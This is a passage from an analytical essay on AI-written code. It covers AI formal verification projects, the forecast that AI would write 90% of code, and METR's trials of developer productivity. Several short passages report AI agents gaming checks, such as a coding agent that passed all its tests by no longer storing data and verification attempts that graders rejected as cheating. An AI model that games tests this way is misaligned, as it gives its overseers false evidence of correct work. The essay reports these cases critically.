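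GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. The 340 or so it failed to prove all fell in 16 projects, an average of 21 each. If the failures had been scattered at random, almost no project would have been complete, because each has about 63 specifications on average. Ye and colleagues think that the unproved specifications in a project usually depend on a few shared invariants that the agent never found. OpenAI has since released two newer generations of its top model, so an agent could probably now complete more than 27 projects.

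In five cases, an agent wrote a simpler, less efficient algorithm to replace one that was hard to verify. This is legitimate, since the specifications had no speed requirement. The repaired sorting specification has none either, so a program that tries every ordering of the list until it finds a sorted one would satisfy it, even though 20 numbers have more than two quintillion orderings.

### Proofs about real software

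In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied the method to software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the work. They started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries. Each test contains an implicit specification, that the program should not crash, and Anthropic turned this into a statement about all inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement is that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

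Claude proved this for 239 entry points in 123 libraries in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The Russian news site OpenNET (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. It could not complete a proof for some programs.

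For comparison, *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) cites the best-known verification project done by people, that of the operating-system kernel seL4, which took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. The labour required has fallen enormously since then, but the two projects proved different kinds of things. The seL4 proof covers what the kernel does, which is stronger than proving that a library never crashes, because such a library can still return wrong answers. Anthropic's project included at least one proof of the stronger kind, that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published standard.

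Other work from the autumn of 2026 shows how AI-written proofs are spreading:

- Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof covering the entire run of a Linux program on x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers. AI models did this with expert guidance.
- In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified checkers for the output of solvers like the one Dafny uses, without human code review. One was as fast as the fastest unverified checker.
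- *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) has agents write a faster version of an existing program and prove that it behaves identically. The old program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one, but the new version inherits any bugs.

Cherny has tried formal methods too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that he used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. This produced 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus call the result good news but point out that finding 16 bugs doesn't settle whether the code is now correct.

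### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Galois, in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, argues that it does. Verification consists of constructing proofs, AI has become extraordinarily good at proofs, and so verification can now scale. (Galois sells verification, as does the company Tolmach and Klaus work for.)

In 2025 the evidence looked poor. A system called Seed-Prover proved 78% of formalized problems from past mathematics olympiads, while GPT-5 solved 18% of the vericoding tasks in Lean. But these were different systems, and far more effort went into the olympiad work. The company Harmonic used half a million processors to run Lean for its olympiad work, whereas Bursuc and colleagues gave their models five tries at most of the vericoding tasks. They also suspected that models had been trained on plenty of mathematics in Lean but little software.

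Since then the two have moved closer together. Anthropic reports that Claude took 11 days to write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. Large software proofs also require organising many intermediate results. In *Vero*, nearly all the completed projects relied on a library of shared intermediate results, and agents failed most often on specifications that needed long chains of them. An AI that can organise 29,500 theorems should be able to do better, and the 180 million lines of Rocq suggest that it can.

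Proving code correct still differs technically from proving mathematical theorems. A change to one function can break proofs throughout a project, whereas a theorem stays proved. The Lean team (2026) acknowledged in June that one standard step, generating from the code the statements to be proved, had not yet scaled in proof assistants.

The biggest difference, though, is in the statements to be proved. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what it means. The projects in *Vero* needed an average of 63 specifications each, and people had to review every specification.

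### The specification gap

The specification gap is the difference between what a specification requires and what people want from the program. A checker cannot detect it. *Vero* lets agents prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. *Vero* has no such test for a specification that is too easy to satisfy, like the first version of the sorting specification.

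The gap has already caused trouble in code checked by tests instead of proofs. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The change passed all the tests. A proof would not have helped unless somebody had thought to require that the data be stored. Lorica also describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. That is the essential property, but a program that leaves files uncompressed would also have it.

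An AI trying to pass the checker has a reason to look for such openings. In *Vero*, 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unfinished were ones the graders had rejected as cheating. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* warns that agents can "just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software", and proposes, among other measures, protecting the specifications from the agents. Checkers can also have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a recent one in Lean's kernel and advises readers to run some tests of their own before relying on AI-written Lean code.

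Every proof about software also assumes a model of the machine. Anthropic's machine model treats each program as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed memory budget, and it simplifies the behavior of Linux. If the real hardware or operating system behaves differently, the guarantee may not hold. Proofs about compiled programs do at least remove the need to trust the compiler, as Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*.

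Users' intentions are harder to capture. A database has a fairly clear job, but Keles doubts that any uniform notion of correctness exists for a user interface, where much depends on taste. Even where rules exist, programmers often don't write them down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that violate these unwritten rules and rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. A proof that a program doesn't crash would miss these bugs too.

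In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues wrote that people had applied formal verification to only a tiny fraction of real software. Keles guesses that AI has since increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, but he would like people to drop that phrase and name the properties they proved. *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (Leangineering, 2026) shows why. It describes a blogging site from October written entirely, including its user interface, in a language made for proofs. Only a few of the site's properties have proofs, and the case that the whole site works rests on two ordinary test suites.

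## The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

Very little AI-written code comes with a proof. AI companies more often publish figures for how much of their code AI writes, and the best-known forecast of that share came from Amodei. He made it on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, when the moderator asked whether AI would let people do more or leave them idle on a basic income. He said we were not far from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, AI might be writing "essentially all of the code". The transcript is in the Council's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

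Under this forecast, AI should have been writing 90% of the code by 10 September 2025 at the latest, and might have been writing nearly all of it by 10 March 2026. The second prediction is weaker because Amodei said "may". He put no probability on either. The 70 or 80 percent confidence he expressed earlier in the conversation was about AI matching Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years.

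He also didn't say whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic, but then spoke about the world. Fortune (2025) reported the forecast in the wider sense, as 90% of "all the code produced". In a photo caption, the same article dropped the "may" and stated that AI would be writing all code within a year.

Amodei went on to say, in remarks that received less press coverage, that a programmer would still have to specify what the program should do, make the overall design decisions, fit the new code to code that others had written and judge whether the design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as these tasks remained, and thought it would eventually take over the tasks as well. His forecast covered who would write the code but not whether the code would be correct.

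### Inside Anthropic

Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the share was more than 80% by May. That still appears to fall short of 90%, eight months after the first deadline, and it is well short of "essentially all", two months after the second.

Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher number, 90% or more. According to a footnote in the June report, their estimate includes scripts and experimental code, much of which never reaches the product, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic calls the 80% conservative because its attribution system has gaps and because other software, not people, generated some of the lines not credited to Claude.

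The higher number has since appeared in coverage of Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. On 26 October the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before such a sale. The next day LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) put the share at 90% of Claude's own code. Anthropic filed an amended version in early November, and Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*, reported that in it the company credits Claude with over 90% of its "new code". That phrase could mean merged lines, in which case the share has grown since May, or everything that anyone at the company wrote, in which case Anthropic may only be repeating what its leaders had already said.

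A company has good reason to be careful in a prospectus, since investors can sue over false statements. But the regulator doesn't check the numbers, and the cover page states that the regulator has not judged the document's accuracy.

Individual accounts also suggest the change came slightly later than Amodei forecast. Cherny stopped editing code by hand in November 2025. An employee quoted in the June report, in a remark from May 2026 at the latest, had not written any code for about five months. Both reached 100% a couple of months after the deadline for 90%, though they may not be typical.

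Amodei's remarks about what programmers would still do have proved more accurate than his dates. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company's hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise and implementation. Employees also spend time on "meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of what their agents are doing. Writing a project's code is also very different from running the project, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" only 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

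### One week of work, five different shares

How much can the choice of denominator matter? Suppose a small team produces the following in a week. (The numbers are invented.)

- It merges 10,000 lines. Claude wrote 8,000 of them, people wrote 1,200, and other software generated 800 automatically.
- It also writes 10,000 lines of scripts and experiments that it later throws away. Claude wrote 9,700 of these and people wrote 300.
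- The merged lines arrive in 100 commits, which are saved batches of changes. Claude made 40 large ones, people made 55 small ones, and other software made five.

| What the team counts | Claude's part | Total | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines | 8,000 | 10,000 | 80% |
| Merged lines, leaving out automatically generated ones | 8,000 | 9,200 | 87% |
| All lines, including throwaway scripts | 17,700 | 20,000 | 89% |
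| All lines, leaving out automatically generated ones | 17,700 | 19,200 | 92% |
| Commits | 40 | 100 | 40% |

The team could truthfully report that Claude writes 40%, 80% or 92% of its code. The gap between the last two is about the same as the gap between Anthropic's two figures. Commits are the worst of these measures for this purpose because a one-line correction counts as much as a new module. Throwaway scripts raise the share because nobody has to maintain them, so people are happy to leave them entirely to AI.

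A second problem is that, even when everyone agrees on the denominator, AI's share of code can rise because AI writes more or because people write less, and the two are easy to confuse. According to Anthropic, a typical engineer there merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (The report's introduction uses 2021–2025 as the baseline instead.) The number had been flat for four years. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models started to work alone for longer.

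An engineer's daily output in 2024, nearly all of it written by hand, can be counted as one unit. If engineers had kept writing one unit a day and Claude had added seven more, Claude's share would be 7/8, or 87.5%, even though no one was typing less than before. At a share of exactly 80%, the lines not credited to Claude would be 20% of eight units, or 1.6 units, which is more than the engineer's whole output in 2024.

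Anthropic's engineers are probably not typing more than they used to. Some of the 1.6 units is automatically generated code, some is Claude's work that the company failed to attribute, and the remainder may be smaller because Claude's share is given as "more than 80%". The calculation also combines a figure for a typical engineer with one for the whole codebase. Still, most of what Claude writes is additional code, so "AI writes 80% of our code" doesn't mean "our people write 80% less code". The amount of extra code doesn't measure useful output, and Anthropic itself says that eight almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

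### Outside Anthropic

Fortune took the forecast to mean all the code in the world, and there is much less evidence for that version. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that in mid-2026 Claude Code accounted for 4.5% of all public commits on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week.

This is far below 90%, but it covers only one of several competing products. It also counts commits, which have the drawbacks described above, and only public ones. If 2.6 million is 4.5% of the total, there were about 58 million public commits a week, while GitHub as a whole was handling 275 million. Assuming the figures cover the same period, nearly four-fifths of commits were in private projects, where most commercial programming happens and which outsiders can't see.

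The figure of 2.6 million leaves out Claude Code's private commits, while the 275 million total includes everyone's private commits, so dividing one by the other does not show that Claude Code makes 1% of all commits.

GitHub's growth suggests a much larger AI share. The site recorded roughly one billion commits in 2025, or about 19 million a week. By mid-2026 the weekly figure was about 275 million. If people were still making commits at the 2025 rate, the other 256 million a week, or 93%, would be new. Some of the increase must have other causes, such as new users and automated accounts that write little code, and the two counts may not cover exactly the same things. Still, it is hard to think of anything except AI agents that could have multiplied activity by 14 so quickly.

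Even on this generous interpretation, Amodei's date was too early. The billion commits cover all of 2025, including nearly four months after his September deadline, so most of the surge came later. *November Inflection* also dates the change in its author's own work as a programmer to November 2025. On the wider reading, the 90% forecast looks wrong by its date, and it is unknown whether the world has reached 90% since then. On the narrower reading, in which Amodei meant companies like his own, the forecast probably came true between a few months and a year late, depending on which of Anthropic's counts one uses.

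Figures from Meta can also show why the share of code written by AI matters less than it seems to. According to Linford, AI agents at Meta wrote 220% more code but shipped only 36% more features. If both percentages use the same baseline, each feature took about 2.4 times as much code as before (3.2/1.36). More code per feature isn't necessarily bad, since some of it may be tests. But somebody may later have to read or repair each extra line, and it raises the AI share whether or not the feature needed it.

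### Is the code any good?

Amodei evidently thinks so. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI models in general were beginning to do professional work and that in programming they had gone beyond it. According to Anthropic's June report, good code has to work, and other engineers have to be able to understand it and build on it.

For the first part, the company looked at its staff's Claude Code sessions. It sorted the tasks into four levels of difficulty, from trivial to open-ended, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. A session counted as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from about 26% in November 2025 to 76% in May 2026.

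In one such case, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days.

Anthropic concludes from results like these that "Claude writes code that works." One weakness in the evidence is that another Claude model judged the sessions, and it might be lenient towards work like its own. Anthropic checked for this kind of bias in a different experiment, in which a Claude judge compared models' suggestions for the next step in a research session with what the human researcher had done. When the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the model's only about 20% of the time. So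 a Claude judge can prefer a person's choice to a model's, at least when it knows how things turned out.

I would worry more about the corrections.

The success rate depends on users noticing mistakes, so a bug that surfaces a month later doesn't count against the session that produced it. An engineer who no longer reads the code closely will also correct less of it. Anthropic's staff have stepped in steadily less often for a year, which could be because Claude makes fewer errors, people check less, or both.

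Results from the running product avoid this problem. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. That figure is a guess, but the drop in errors is a change in how the software behaves, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code.

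Anthropic has only its staff's impressions of whether other engineers can build on the code, and the staff don't all agree. The June report nevertheless states in a summary line, without qualification, that Claude's code is on a par with human code, and The Next Web repeated the unqualified claim. Anthropic also expected Claude's code to be better than human code within the year.

Independent evidence is less favorable, though it's also older. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, the month of Amodei's first deadline, so the study is a reasonable guide to the code AI was writing when it was supposed to be writing 90% of it. A year later, the best agent's success rate on Real-SWE, a small set of tasks from private company code, was about half of Anthropic's 76%. The tasks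 are different, but Real-SWE doesn't rely on a user to notice errors.

Human code is a low standard in some respects. Within weeks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software, much of which must predate AI coding. Linford reported that AI found decades-old bugs in PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, faster than the project's reviewers could deal with them. The number of fixes carried back to the release branch rose from 724 last year to 1,169. These findings don't measure the rate of flaws in AI-written code. A fair comparison would require tracking human and AI code of the same age and purpose, and searching both equally hard for flaws.

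### Why equal quality would not be enough

Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it merges. In the company's retrospective test, such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is encouraging because skilled engineers had missed all of them, but about two-thirds would still have got through. The report doesn't give the number of false alarms, which matters when people have to deal with each one.

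Even if Claude's code now has no more bugs per line than human code, as Anthropic's staff believe, the total number of bugs can still grow. In a rough model where bugs are proportional to lines of code, an engineer who merges eight times as many lines also merges eight times as many bugs. If automated review removes a third of them, 5.3 times as many remain. To bring the number back to its 2024 level, Claude would have to write code with about 81% fewer bugs per line than people do. The model is crude, since a bug in a rarely used tool does less harm than one in the main product, and the one-third figure comes only from bugs that caused incidents.

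A high share of AI-written code is still some evidence that the code is good, because Anthropic's engineers have to keep working with what they merge and would be unlikely to accept so much from Claude if it kept breaking. The strength of that evidence depends on how carefully they review the code before accepting it. Anthropic says that human review has already become a bottleneck, and Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. As AI's share rises, people read less of each change, so a merge becomes weaker evidence that the code is correct.

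## Trials and surveys of whether AI makes developers faster

The amount of code people merge is also a poor guide to how much faster they work. A randomised trial measures this more directly. Researchers choose at random which developers may use AI, or on which tasks, so any consistent difference in working time should come from the AI. METR ran such a trial in the first half of 2025, and the result surprised many people, including the developers who took part.

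### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe the trial. They recruited 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had five years' experience on their project, which was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The trial worked like this:

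1. Each developer listed real issues that needed work, such as bug reports and feature requests, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours.
2. For each issue, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. If so, they could choose any tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available.
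4. The developer did the work, sent it through the project's usual review and recorded the time spent.

Developers defined the tasks before random assignment, so splitting the same work into more pull requests or writing longer code couldn't make AI look productive.

The developers in the trial finished 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Beforehand, they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economics experts expected a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts expected 38%. The issues took 19% longer when developers could use AI. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

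The raw difference in average times was even bigger, at 34%. But by chance the coin flips had put slightly harder issues in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting the equation

log *T* = *α* + *β*·*A* + *δ*·log *F*

where *T* is the time an issue took, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The *F* term accounts for difficulty, and *e^β* is the factor by which AI changed the time, which came out at 1.19. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so AI may have cost these developers very little time or a great deal.

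### Why they were slower

The slowdown is surprising because the developers didn't have to use AI and could have stopped if it wasted their time. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One of those five was that the developers didn't notice they were losing time, so they had no reason to stop.

The other four factors help explain why AI slowed the developers down. They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was greater on the kinds of issue they were most expert in. The projects were large and complicated, which developers said made the AI perform worse. Much of what they knew about the code was not written down, such as which odd-looking line has to stay because older data depends on it. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and when they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time checking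 and cleaning up its output.

The evidence was unclear on ten other explanations, including lack of practice. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with it was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the tool takes time to learn. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and the speedup for the two together was roughly zero.

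Distraction may also explain some of the slowdown. Replying to *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a post by a participant called Ruby, one commenter blamed the temptation to multitask while the AI is working. Screen recordings show somewhat more idle time when developers could use AI, and one developer admitted to spending the waits on Twitter. But the waits took up only about 4% of the time, so distraction could explain much of the slowdown only if developers were slow to return to work after the AI finished.

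Becker and colleagues found evidence against six explanations, including cheating, outdated models and an unfamiliar editor. They warn that the sample is too small for firm conclusions about any one of them.

The trial is also too narrow to describe programmers in general. Another reply to Ruby's post argued that AI probably slows down everyone except the most incompetent programmers doing routine work. The trial gives little support for this, because it tested AI where a human expert has the largest advantage. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on new projects or in unfamiliar code. The models in the trial are also nearly two years old now.

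### Trials that found speedups

AI usually makes developers faster when researchers choose the task. In the best-known study, GitHub researchers had 95 developers build a web server, and those with GitHub's Copilot assistant finished 55.8% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, criticizes the fact that this single two-hour exercise became the most repeated productivity figure in the field. The task was very basic, and the AI models' training data probably included many similar programs.

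Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task and estimated that AI cut the time they took by about 21%, though the confidence interval was wide.

In *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers with AI assistants had a median completion time 30.7% shorter than those without. Other developers then extended the resulting programs without AI, to test whether AI-assisted code is harder for the next person to work on. Their median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it, but times varied so much that this difference could easily be chance. The study found no sign that AI-assisted code took longer to extend, but the data could not rule this out.

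A larger experiment at three companies looked at developers' ordinary work and found that those with AI produced 26% more pull requests. But people can raise that number by making each pull request smaller. The gains were largest among less experienced developers. This fits METR's result, since the developers in METR's trial were very experienced.

Most of these experiments tested AI from 2024 or earlier, and all of them compared having AI with not having it. For many programmers, the practical choice is now between one model and a better one. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, a study from November 2026, reports that developers who switched to a higher-scoring model did not get more done.

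According to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), earlier comparisons of coding agents did not separate the effects of the model, the tool and the people using it.

### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

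| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| the original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| ten of them, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that AI had gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up a little, though both new intervals include zero. METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

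Developers' reluctance to work without AI distorted the results in two ways. Some refused to join a study that would take AI away for half of their tasks, so METR lost the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

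Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. Using AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the study, the measured saving is zero.

Some developers did not finish tasks they had submitted when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. Timing the work had also become difficult, because developers would start an agent and work on something else until it was done.

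METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless states that more recent models cause "material acceleration". That is probably right, but the claim rests more on METR's reasoning about the missing people and tasks than on the measured times. Developers' reluctance to give up AI is weaker evidence of a speedup than it seems, because 69% of the developers in the first trial kept using Cursor after the study ended, even though AI had slowed the group down. They may have found the work less tiring with AI.

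### Faster at what?

Even if someone could measure speed perfectly, there would still be a problem, because people choose different tasks when they have AI. In a note on uplift, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still divides the day equally and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

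- The old day's work took eight hours and would now take six, an uplift of 1.33.
- The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, an uplift of 1.5.
- The uplift in value lies somewhere in between. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √16 to √32, or by a factor of 1.41.

The gaps between the three figures grow as AI gets better at some tasks. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the figures become 1.67, 3 and 2.24. An engineer could accurately say that AI had made today's work three times faster, even though that work was worth only 2.24 times as much. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people do only because AI has made it quick.

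Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3x. Three differently worded questions about value had medians between 1.4x and 2x, so respondents apparently distinguish between the two.

These estimates are only opinions. METR found respondents mainly through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of 10x or more. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

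Survey respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's trial, which was running at the time, measured a slowdown, although its participants believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, which would make them 1.25 times as fast. The survey and the trial asked different people different questions, but the survey estimate is much closer to what developers in the trial believed than to what METR measured.

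### Anthropic's fourfold estimate

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from Anthropic, which polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026 about Mythos Preview, its newest model. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. In an earlier staff survey, Anthropic employees reported that AI had made them 50% more productive.

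Those last words should exclude Cadillac tasks. By METR's reasoning, if staff were four times faster at their old work, the value of their work would have risen at least fourfold. But METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys base their answers on the tasks they do now, which would inflate the result. Anthropic also expects that the true figure was "somewhat lower", since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, and it cites METR's research on developers who overestimate their gains. It still considers it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

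The developers in METR's trial thought their tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's 4x by 1.5 gives 2.7x. This is only a rough correction, based on 16 people using much weaker tools.

Greenblatt thinks even that would be too high. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he complained that Anthropic had first published the figure with almost no details of the survey. He suggested asking how much faster all employees would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, for the company to do equally well without AI. His low-confidence guess was about 1.55x. If he came to believe the answer was 4x, he would expect an Automated Coder in about 1.3 years instead of four. Hiring four times as many people would be much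 less useful than making everyone four times faster, so respondents could give very different answers if a survey doesn't specify which to estimate.

### Amdahl's law

Part of the disagreement may come from people thinking about their coding and forgetting the rest of their job. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the effect of speeding up only one part of a process. If that part takes up a fraction *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

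1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Take a developer who spends four hours of an eight-hour day coding and the other four on meetings, design and review. If coding becomes eight times faster, it takes half an hour. The day's work now takes 4.5 hours, and 8/4.5 is about 1.8.

Even if coding took no time at all, the other four hours would remain, so the developer could never be more than twice as fast. An eightfold speedup in coding alone would make the developer four times as fast only if coding made up 86% of the job. If Anthropic's staff were right about the 4x, either they used to spend most of their time coding or AI also helps them with a lot of other work.

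Work other than writing code can also grow, because people have to review the extra code. Review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a two-year study of a company that set itself a "2x" mandate, and its title describes the same problem.

### From eight times the code to twice the work

Amdahl's law assumes that the developer does the same mix of work as before. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that Anthropic's staff can't be doing the same mix. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding was half the job, even instant coding could only double all output, including code. But Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to (the figure discussed above with the 90% forecast). They must have chosen to write much more code for each hour of other work, and Kwa infers that the code is worth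 something.

His simplest model is a standard one from economics, called Cobb-Douglas:

value = code^*β* × other work^(1−*β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. He assumes that AI helps only with coding, so the amount of other work stays the same. If the amount of code rises eightfold, value rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. METR's example of the documents and pull requests uses the same square-root rule.

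The model assumes a value for the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. It is 0 when code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher when one can replace the other. Kwa calculated what a range of values would imply, given eight times as much code.

| *σ* | Speedup in coding | Share of time spent coding now | Uplift |
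|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The estimated uplift hardly changes with *σ*, which measures how easily code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, people spend less of their time coding as it gets faster, so only an enormous coding speedup could have produced so much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speedup is enough. The estimate is especially stable because the effect of *σ* almost cancels out when the amount of code grows by a factor close to *e*², or about 7.4. Kwa also tried a version in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, and got 2.33x to 2.66x. His overall estimate was about 2.5x.

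He was much less sure about the value of one half for *β*. In the simplest model, the uplift is exactly 2 when *β* is one third, because 8^(1/3) = 2. So if Anthropic's researchers used to spend less than a third of their time coding, the model gives an uplift below 2. The estimate could also be too low. If AI makes the non-coding work 1.3 times faster, the estimate rises from 2.83x to 3.22x.

The more serious objections concern the eightfold increase itself. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers had some issues on which they could use AI and some on which they couldn't, and their code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could. Kwa took 1.83 as a rough central figure, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84x and 2.08x. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Code per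 person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and has since more than tripled without the models becoming noticeably wordier.

Some of the extra code may also be nearly useless. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check, which nobody would have done by hand. Nate Rush, who helped lead METR's first trial, agreed that an uplift of 2x was plausible but thought Kwa was relying too heavily on one number. Rush estimated that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x. In Kwa's simplest model, a 2.5x increase gives an uplift of about 1.6x, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess.

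Kwa's argument also depends on people dividing their time sensibly. He admits that coding with AI may be more fun, so people may do more of it than the work requires. One commenter argued that if extra code is a poor substitute for other work, then producing eight times as much is a sign that people are misusing their time. The same commenter suspected that most of the new code goes into products such as Claude Code, which can help the company without advancing its research. Another, who builds software with agents, reported that finding good product ideas had become the bottleneck, and that agents had made ideas easier to test but no easier to come up with.

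In the figures from Meta, code grew much faster than features, which suggests that the discount for wordy and low-value code can be much larger than Kwa allows. Anthropic could check its own case with a method proposed by a commenter, which is to have an AI delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code and then compare how much is left.

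## METR's time horizon as a measure of how long agents can work

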